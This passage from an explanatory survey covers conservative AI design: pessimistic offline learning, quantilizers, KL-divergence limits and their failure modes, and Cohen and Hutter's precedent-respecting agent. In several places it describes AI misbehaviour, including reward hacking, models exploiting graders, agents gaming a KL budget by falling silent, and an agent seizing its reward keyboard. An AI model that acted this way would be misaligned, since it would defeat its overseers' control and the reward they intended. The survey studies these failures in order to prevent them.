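| $140 (tried) | $4,200 | $2,300 |

The pessimist charges $100 because that price has the highest guaranteed revenue. The opportunist charges $130 because the most it can lose is less than the $1,500 it might miss by staying at $100. If the untried price were $120, both would charge $100.

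Bian and colleagues prove that a pessimistic seller will never choose an untried price when the lower limit on demand at that price comes from a higher price, even if the untried price is the best of all. In the worst case, $130 sells only as many seats as $140 does, for $10 less each, so the seller prefers $140, and more records at $140 would not change that.

Opportunism can backfire when the limits are loose. Suppose the airline has tried only $140, has 200 seats a week to fill, and is considering $50. Weekly revenue at $50 could be anywhere from $1,500 to $10,000. The worst-case regret is $2,700 for charging $50 and $5,800 for charging $140, so the opportunist chooses $50. If only 40 people want a seat at that price, the airline loses $2,200 a week compared with staying at $140.

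In simulations, Bian and colleagues gave each method 50 past sales histories, ten possible prices and an initial stock of 15 items. The opportunistic method earned the most in most settings, and its advantage was especially clear when the logged prices were about half the best price. It chose prices missing from the log in almost every setting. The pessimistic method did so only when the highest price was missing, and standard offline learning methods never did.

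The opportunistic method also earned the most in a test with the Expedia flight records. Conservative Q-Learning came second, slightly ahead of the pessimistic method that uses limits on demand, and an ordinary pessimistic method came last. But the test used a simulated market fitted to those records, and the price treated as untried appears in them only twice, so the result is weak evidence about what that price would really have earned.

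Bian and colleagues recommend pessimism for firms that a bad decision could bankrupt, and opportunism for firms that can absorb a loss. Both kinds of firm may know equally little about an untried price, but the same loss of revenue does more damage to the first kind.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also keep a learner safe when its rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline learning methods on a range of simulated robot tasks.

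In one task, a one-legged robot must hop forward quickly without falling. In a log of mediocre attempts, the robot stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. Li and colleagues trained agents on this log with ATAC, a pessimistic method that judges a policy by an unfavourable value estimate consistent with the data. The robot stayed up for 808 steps when the agent was trained with the true rewards, and for more than 997 when it was trained with any of the three kinds of wrong reward.

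The table gives ATAC's scores on four of the logs, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert.

| Log | Logged behaviour | Imitation | True rewards | All zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre attempts | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, varied attempts | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Two-legged walker, mediocre attempts | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
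| Cheetah, mediocre and expert attempts | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

Li and colleagues attribute the good results to what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic learner gives low values to actions that might lead it out of the logged situations, now or later, so it favors actions that keep it where it has data for as long as possible. The hopper's attempts ended when it fell, and longer attempts usually had higher scores. Staying within the data therefore requires the agent to keep hopping, even if its rewards carry no information about hopping.

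An imitator that copies the operators one action at a time may repeat the actions from failed attempts, including those just before a fall, because they are in the log too. A pessimistic learner that looks ahead can avoid an action that was common in the log but led to a dead end.

The explanation requires a condition Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Among the policies that stay within the data, those that score well on the wrong rewards must also score well on the true ones. A log from an ideal expert meets this condition, because the only way to stay within the data is to behave like the expert. Even the log of mediocre hopping meets it well enough.

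The cheetah's log does not meet the condition. All attempts at this task last 1,000 steps, however slowly the cheetah runs, so an agent can run badly and still stay within the data. With wrong rewards, ATAC did worse than simple imitation. The varied hopper log has a weaker version of the same problem. It contains more ways to stay upright, so the agent needs better rewards to choose among them. A more varied log can therefore allow a learner to find a better policy but also make mistakes in the rewards more harmful.

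The results also depend on how pessimistic the method is. On the log of the walker's mediocre attempts, Conservative Q-Learning scored 81 with the true rewards but between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones.

The agents had some indirect help from the true rewards. For each log and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of a method and kept the one that scored best on the true task. Before training on wrong rewards, they also removed the moments of falling from the hopper and walker logs, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling over. This editing required knowing that falling was bad, but it didn't explain the high scores by itself, since ATAC with true rewards scored 88 on the edited log of mediocre hopping.

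In a separate safety test, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 logs and trained ordinary pessimistic methods on what remained. One of these methods, ATAC, stayed within the permitted level of unsafe behaviour on about half of the tasks. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, its unsafe behaviour was 2.8 to 6 times the permitted level. Deleting unsafe steps cannot guarantee safety if no policy can easily stay within the remaining data.

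### What caution costs

A pessimistic owner who never opens valve B never gets the data that might justify opening it. If valve B is good, the daily loss of 1/2 adds up to 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. A hospital that followed the same rule would adopt a new treatment only if its existing results were worse than the worst result the new treatment might produce.

People are also likely to overlook the benefits they lose by avoiding an untried action. If the owners open valve B and it bursts the pipes, everyone can see the damage and trace it to the decision. But the log doesn't show what they missed if they leave a good valve closed. An owner who judges decision rules by the losses in the log will therefore tend to overrate caution.

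Staying within the data does more damage when the logged behaviour is itself harmful. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner may reproduce social biases in its data, and that correcting the rewards may not prevent this. The same tendency to stay within the data that protected the hopper from wrong rewards can also stop a learner from responding to corrected ones.

Suppose the owners discover that valve A has been polluting a river, and that its true reward is −1 a day. Valve B still yields either 1 or −10. An owner who minimises regret would now open valve B with probability 2/11, or about 18%, and a Bayesian would open it if the probability that it is good were above about 82%. A maximin owner would keep polluting the river unless the harm from valve A exceeded 10 a day. Pessimism alone gives the owner no way to find out whether valve B is good, so the owner might do better by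 asking a mentor who knows more about it.

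## Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

A learner can also be cautious by acting much as people did before it. If a plant has run safely for years, a policy that differs only slightly from its operators' should be fairly safe too. We can prove this for one way of measuring the difference, even if nobody can say in advance what might go wrong.

### A limit on harm that nobody has defined

Write β for the demonstrator's policy, π for the new policy and x for a course of events. Let h(x) be the harm that x does, which is zero or more. Suppose that the importance ratio π(x)/β(x) never exceeds some number C. Then

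average harm under π = Σ π(x) h(x) = Σ [π(x)/β(x)] × β(x) h(x) ≤ C × Σ β(x) h(x)

The last sum is the demonstrator's average harm, so the new policy does at most C times as much. The proof requires only that h is never negative, so it covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. It also holds in every environment, because both policies act in the same one. The owners don't need to know what valve B does, as long as they know that the demonstrator's behaviour does little harm.

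In the earlier example, the operators open valve B one day in a hundred and the owner proposes opening it one day in ten, so the average daily harm can grow at most tenfold. In the actual log the operators never open B, so any policy that might open it has an infinite ratio, and only "always open A" has a finite C.

No looser condition would give the same protection, because if π makes some course of events more than C times as likely as β does, a harm that comes only from that course of events violates the bound.

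### Choosing at random from the best

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method built on this bound, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over plans, such as those a person might make, ranks the plans by their estimated value, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If a person is equally likely to make any of 1,000 plans and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks one of the top ten, raising the probability of each from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. No plan's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so C is 100 here.

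If one in a million of the person's plans would cause a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The chance is that high only if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always picks the plan with the highest estimate, even if that plan is disastrous. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises the proposal, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this limit.

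A smaller q gives higher estimates and weaker protection. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits a plan's true value into an explicit part, which the program can score, and a hidden part, which it can't. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrator's true value by k on average, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. As an invented example, suppose the demonstrator's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005.

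| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until something fails, possibly suddenly. An owner who looked only at the scores in the table would see an improvement in every row.

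The best strategy also depends on the direction in which the scores can be wrong. Carey compares the guarantees in three cases:

- If the scores can overrate a plan by any amount but underrate it only by a known amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If they can underrate a plan by any amount but overrate it only by a known amount, the best guarantee comes from either picking the top score or imitating the demonstrator.
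- If they can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

The third case is difficult because the demonstrator's hidden harms and benefits may cancel out. Suppose half of a doctor's decisions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The average effect is zero, which looks safe, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half. The average harm would then double from 50 to 100, which is still within the bound, but there would be no good left to offset it.

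Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this as cheating. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task.

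The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks, because the reinforcement learners exploited the flawed scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the car task and at pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. It also assumes an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations.

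### Ordinary steps and extraordinary plans

The bound applies to whole sequences of events. If each step has its own limit instead, the ratios multiply. A limit of 1.1 per step allows a ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, over 100 steps. A disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a million attempts could then happen up to 1.4% of the time. Keeping the overall ratio below 100 would require a limit of about 1.047 per step.

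The earlier example of the plant's pipes shows how this can go wrong. The operators forgot one flush in twenty and missed four in a row about once in 160,000 weeks. A policy with a limit of 10 per flush could skip half of them, so it would miss any given four in a row with a probability of 1 in 16, which is 10,000 times the operators' rate. The pipes would burst even though each missed flush, taken alone, looks like something the operators often do.

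An agent can do the same with choices that are not careless. Suppose it makes 20 decisions, and in each a person would be equally likely to take either of two options. A person would then produce any particular sequence with a probability of about one in a million. A limit of 2 per decision lets the agent produce any sequence it chooses with certainty. If one sequence would cause a disaster, perhaps because another computer reads the pattern as an instruction, the limit does not prevent it.

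Applying the limit to the whole plan solves this but leaves the agent very little freedom. With an overall ratio of at most 100, it can control only six such choices, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128.

The compounding also matters in training, because many methods limit how far each update can move a policy from its previous version. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online discussion, suggests that such limits may help explain why language models seem less prone to bizarre strategies than the game-playing programs of the 2010s. But over 100 updates, a ratio limit of 1.1 per update also allows a total ratio of about 13,800. One commenter argues that a penalty for moving away from the original model mostly keeps individual sentences natural. A model could still write long, fluent paragraphs that end in a decision to exploit its reward.

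The bound also doesn't automatically extend to whatever a quantilizer builds. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI replies to a similar worry that people would rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either. That limits the probability of the handover to C times the base rate, but it doesn't limit what the maximizer does afterwards.

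### Other measures of closeness

Developers of language models usually limit a different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the importance ratio, where the average is over what the new policy does:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/β(x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If π gives positive probability to an action β never takes, the divergence is infinite, so a KL limit rules out opening valve B, just as a ratio limit does.

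It guards much less well against events that are merely rare. Suppose β gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, and a policy has a budget of 1 nat. The cheapest way to raise the disaster's probability to p is to scale everything else down evenly, which leaves two outcomes to consider:

KL = p ln(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/0.999999]

At p = 0.095 the first term is 0.095 × 11.46 = 1.089 and the second is 0.905 × (−0.0998) = −0.090, for a total of almost exactly 1. A limit of 1 nat therefore allows the disaster to happen about 9.5% of the time, which is 95,000 times the base rate. The limit allows such a large increase because the logarithm of that ratio is only about 11.5 nats, and it is weighted by the 9.5% probability of the disaster.

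Making the disaster rarer in the base policy does surprisingly little to limit how likely it can become under a new policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that if the disaster has probability δ under the base policy β, the highest probability it can have under a new policy π with a fixed KL budget shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ). With a limit on the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/β − 1)² under β, this maximum shrinks in proportion to √δ.

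Another common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. The table shows the highest probability each limit allows.

| Base probability | Ratio at most 10 | Chi-squared at most 1 | KL at most 1 nat | Total variation at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a million | 4.3% | 10% |
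| Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero | 10% |

Total variation does worst because it applies the same penalty for moving probability to any action, however strange. An optimizer will then move all the probability it can to the action with the highest expected reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation limit only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of someone trustworthy. At the plant, a learner that wrongly scores valve B highest could open it one day in ten.

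A KL limit implies only a weak limit on the harm rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a standard inequality to show that a limit of κ nats keeps the harm rate within √(κ/2) of the base model's. Guaranteeing a change of at most one percentage point requires κ to be no more than 0.0002. The guarantee applies only to the prompts and instructions for which the developers measured the divergence. If they measured it with a safety instruction in place, the guarantee does not cover ordinary chats without one.

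### Rare errors in the reward

These limits matter most when the reward is wrong. Developers often train a language model to score well with an automated judge while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(b × score), where b is the strength of optimization.

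*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) shows how this can amplify a rare error. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's outputs is bad, and the judge scores bad outputs 1 point above good ones. With b = 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model gives one 69% of the time. Developers who checked 1,000 of the original model's outputs would have had a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, in which case the judge would have looked reliable.

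Dandapanthula and colleagues propose having experts check outputs that training might favour, rather than typical outputs. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, all equally likely, and each expert label corrects the judge's score for one output. Their theorem implies that even about 700,000 labels on ordinary samples would probably leave the trained model with at least a 20% chance of a bad output. About 1,500 labels on samples chosen by their method would probably be enough to correct every error. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, their method also reduced the exploitation of flawed judges, while labels on ordinary samples did not. But the method assumes a limit on how wrong the judge can be, and they acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this limit.

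Without such a limit, a KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². A policy can add about 20 to its average reward by raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. It can gain the same amount by raising the probability of an error above a million from one in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, which produces a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. The measured reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the divergence approaches zero and the outputs are, on average, no more useful than before.

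Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is compatible with very good results if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. In one case, using the highest-scoring text they could find 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

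### Staying close to an imitation

So far we have assumed that β is the policy of someone trustworthy. In practice nobody can write down a person's policy, so developers use a base policy that has learned to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution undermines the safeguard. There are now three policies: the trusted one, the imitation and the new one. Training makes KL(trusted‖imitation) small, and a limit keeps KL(new‖imitation) small. For safety we need KL(new‖trusted) to be small, but it can still be infinite.

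With ordinary distances this couldn't happen, because two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. KL divergence does not obey this rule, called the triangle inequality. Suppose the operators never open valve B, and an imitator learns from 10,000 days of their actions using a standard formula that gives every action some probability. It gives valve B a probability of 1 in 10,002. The divergence of the operators from this imitation is only 0.0001 nats, and a new policy that copies the imitation has no divergence from it at all. But the new policy's divergence from the operators is infinite, because it sometimes opens valve B. With a budget of 1 nat of divergence from the imitation, the new policy could open B on any given day with a probability of about 15.5%.

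An imitator has seen what the demonstrator did in familiar situations, but many policies fit that record and lead to different actions in new situations. This is the two-environment problem again, with the demonstrator's policy as the unknown. A careful imitator has to give some probability to each policy that fits, and therefore to some actions the demonstrator would never take.

Cohen and colleagues prove how much an optimizer can gain from this uncertainty. Their idealised imitator, known as Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more at first. Programs that predict the record well then gain weight. The proof has four steps.

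1. Choose any event that has not happened yet. For each program that imitates the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until the event and then pursues as much reward as possible.
2. The second program needs only some extra instructions. Their length, Δ bits, covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a small constant.
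3. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. Once it happens, programs that pursue reward have a combined weight of at least 2^−Δ.
4. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The ratio between the two is at most 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

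Their first theorem is that, after an unprecedented event, some policy earns almost the highest reward that the imitator's own predictions allow while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long the policy continues. If Δ were 1,000, the total would be at most 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. An agent with a lower limit on divergence could switch to this policy with some probability, since a one-in-ten chance of switching produces at most a tenth of the divergence.

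This bound does not depend on the demonstrator's good character. More training data helps only because the events still missing from a longer record take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the improvement is extremely slow, since the length of the shortest description of an event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events such as "step number T has arrived". Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step with a short description.

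That step might come long after the agent's lifetime ends, so the second result does not show that an opportunity will arise soon. As evidence that one will, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A patient agent could imitate people and save its KL budget until something simple and new happens.

The theorem shows that a policy can earn high reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The danger also depends on Cohen and colleagues' assumption that near-maximal reward is bad for people, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. The least intuitive part of Δ is the number that sets the reward target, which depends on how probable the imitator found the whole history. Cohen and colleagues note that this number can often be made simple by choosing a suitable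 target, perhaps one with slightly less reward.

A ratio limit on the whole course of events would restrict the switch more tightly. If the total probability of reward-seeking under the imitation were one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most 1 in 10,000. But the theorem sets only a minimum for that probability, so developers would still need to find out how high it is.

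### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model released in 2023. The trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a small program scored the reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

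They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per token. When the penalty was low, the agent ignored it once it had found a high-reward strategy, and when it was high, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

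The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Many quick empty replies gave more total reward than a few cheerful ones. An agent allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agent then used a further one-off amount to stop leaving blank lines, which made room for more replies in the conversation. Agents allowed only 10 nats could carry out just a partial version of this strategy.

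Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people in Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral itself. When they doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the average divergence per token fell, but the share of silent replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

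The experiment supports the part of the theory that says an optimizer can accept a penalty once to push an imitator into a simple pattern, then stay there with little further penalty. However, Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agents did not wait for an unprecedented event. Silence is also simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns strategies that are simple to describe because they maximize reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) similarly lets a mentor take over.

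### What closeness costs

The bound that limits a policy's harm by keeping it close to ordinary behaviour also limits how well it can perform, since the same proof works if h(x) measures success. If a person would solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000.

Recent experiments with KL penalties show the same trade-off. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained on coding tasks without a penalty learned to exploit the program that graded it, and did so 49.8% of the time under the instructions used in training. A strong enough KL penalty reduced this to zero. But the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training, so the penalty had prevented most of the useful learning too.

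*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tries to improve the trade-off by measuring closeness differently. Instead of comparing the actions two policies choose, it compares how often they reach each situation and act in each way there, using the chi-squared divergence. This would catch a policy that skipped many flushes in a row, because the plant would spend much more time with clogged pipes. The method assumes that the flawed reward and the true one have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. If we measure both in standard deviations under that policy, the gain in true reward is at least

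(gain in flawed reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

When r is 0.8 and the flawed reward rises by 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the bound is negative, so improvement isn't guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same assumption. In every environment tested in *Correlated Proxies*, limiting the situations a policy reached gave better results on the true reward than limiting its actions.

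This approach does not always work. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares it with another method on tasks where the best policy is very different from the safe one. In ten runs with each of two divergences, often no penalty strength both prevented exploitation of the reward and kept the real improvements. The correlation is also hard to check for rare disasters. A valve burst that never occurs in the log has no effect on the estimate of r, however much damage it would do.

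### How safe was the demonstrator?

Every guarantee in this approach limits harm to a multiple of the demonstrator's own, so applying one requires knowing how much harm the demonstrator does. Suppose the owners want a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to burst the pipes at most once in 10,000 uses. Its burst rate can be up to 100 times the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator's rate must be at most one in a million. By the rule of three, establishing that at the usual 95% level would take about 3 million demonstrations without a burst. The plant's log has 10,000 days without a burst, which supports a limit of 3 in 10,000 for the operators and therefore 3 in 100 for the quantilizer.

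The demonstrations must also come from the situations in which the new policy will act. A careful driver's record on dry roads is poor evidence of how they would drive on ice. An AI system may face situations that its demonstrators never did, such as having access to thousands of accounts at once. People may also rarely cause disasters partly because they work slowly and colleagues check their work. A program that takes the same actions a million times as often, with nobody checking them, will do more harm in total and may also do more harm per action.

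Sometimes people also want results that no demonstrator could achieve. A chess program can play moves that no grandmaster would consider, and this is welcome because the rules of chess make the result easy to judge and a lost game does no harm. Someone who asks an AI system for a new medicine may need it to do something nobody has done before. Keeping the system close enough to demonstrated behaviour to prevent an unfamiliar disaster may also prevent it from finding the medicine, because neither appears in the record of what people have done.

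## Agents designed not to cause unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues showed how an imitator's uncertainty about what its demonstrator would do after a new event can undermine a KL limit. A designer can use similar uncertainty to make an agent safer. If an agent can't rule out that a new event would lead to disaster, it has a reason not to cause that event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

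*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent designed not to cause unprecedented events. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its history is the record of all its actions, observations and rewards so far. An event is a set of histories that end in an action, such as all those in which someone has just opened valve B. The event happens when the agent's history enters the set, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

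In a simple world, designers could limit the agent to actions it had seen a mentor take in the same situation. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a complex world the same situation hardly ever recurs, and an action that was safe before may no longer be safe. They therefore let the environment depend on the whole history. They assume only that the environment belongs to a countable set of world-models, which can be broad enough to include every environment a computer program could simulate.

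### The worst case among plausible models

The agent starts with a prior weight for each world-model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. It then applies maximin to those models, which means it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value among them.

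Suppose the plant's agent considers three models, with weights of 90%, 7% and 3%. In all three, valve A gives a reward of 1/2 a day. Valve B gives 1 a day in the first model and 0.6 in the second. In the third, opening valve B once destroys the plant, and every later reward is zero. Values are scaled so that a constant daily reward of 1/2 has a value of 1/2.

| β | Models considered | Worst case for valve B | Choice |
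|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | First | 1 | Open B |
| 0.95 | First and second | 0.6 | Open B |
| 0.99 | All three | 0 | Open A |

More days with valve A leave the three weights unchanged, so with β at 0.99 the agent will never open valve B on its own initiative.

### When the mentor chooses

An agent that avoids everything new would never discover that valve B is good, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand individual decisions to a mentor. The agent keeps a set of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action.

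Suppose the agent assigns a 20% probability to the mentor always opening valve B and 80% to the mentor always opening valve A. If β is 0.99 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers on about 4.6% of days. The first time it defers, it learns which kind of mentor it has. If the mentor opens valve B and the plant survives, the agent drops the third model and opens valve B from then on.

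The agent also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero. To ensure this happens only finitely many times, Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number.

They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, to within any margin, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. But this comparison starts from the agent's current situation. If the plant has already burst, the mentor would get no reward from then on either, so the agent matches the mentor however much damage it has done.

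### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is a theorem they call Probably Respecting Precedent. For each class of events that a program can recognise within some limit on time and memory, they construct a suitable set of world-models. If the true environment is in that set, then for any event E in the class and any δ above zero, there is a β below 1 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time, so only an action chosen by the mentor can do that.

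The proof pairs the true environment with a twin that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. Misleading data can lower the weight of the true environment, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the twin will therefore probably stay among the models the agent considers. Any policy that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and will otherwise defer.

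If w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the twin's weight divided by w, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

With w = 1/2 and c = 1/1,000, reducing this to 1% requires a β of 0.999995. A complicated environment might start with a far smaller weight, which would require a β even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for many steps first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

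The same proof covers many events at once. If the weight of the true environment stays high enough to protect against one event, it also protects against every event whose twin has at least as large a c. Designers don't have to list the events, and the probability of failure doesn't grow with the number of events covered. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), an Alignment Forum post by the paper's first author, gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Designers don't have to define this event to cover it, but they do need a limit on how hard the event is to compute.

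### Who takes the last step

The theorem covers only the action that completes an event. Cohen and Hutter show why this matters with an example in which a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. They prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. An observer comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. That would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

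If the observer's conclusion is an event that the theorem covers, the mentor must usually be the one who completes it when β is high. The agent's choices bring the record close to the observer's threshold, and then an ordinary toss by the mentor crosses it. Similarly, an agent at the plant might keep to the guarantee but skip flushes until the deposits are so thick that the pipes burst when the mentor opens valve A as usual.

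One reply in michaelcohen's post is that "taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least a certain probability" is also an event, and the agent causes that event immediately. The theorem can cover it too, but recognising it requires a forecast, so it may fall outside the class of events the designers built the agent for. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability as before, the agent expects no benefit from anything that follows E, so it has no reason to aim for E. It could still bring E closer as a side effect of something else.

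Cohen and Hutter also discuss, less formally, an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose it is 90% confident that its reward is whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard, and 10% confident that its reward is how satisfied its operators are. Honest work would earn 0.8 in either case. Seizing the keyboard would earn 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An agent that maximises expected reward would seize the keyboard, because doing so has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for honest work. An agent with β = 0.95 considers both models, gives seizing the keyboard a worst-case value of 0, and does the honest work.

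According to michaelcohen, this kind of restraint probably needs a much lower β than a strong guarantee against everyone's death. However, it depends on the harmless model having enough weight, and the argument is not rigorous enough by the paper's own standard.

### An imitator that withholds judgment

The same approach can fix the imitator that weakened the KL limit by giving small probabilities to untried actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible demonstrator policies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those policies gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

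Suppose two policies are plausible at the plant. One always opens valve A, and the other opens valve A nine days in ten and valve B otherwise. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two policies' probabilities, which is 0.9 for A and 0 for B, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. A new policy with any finite limit on its KL divergence from this imitator can never open valve B.

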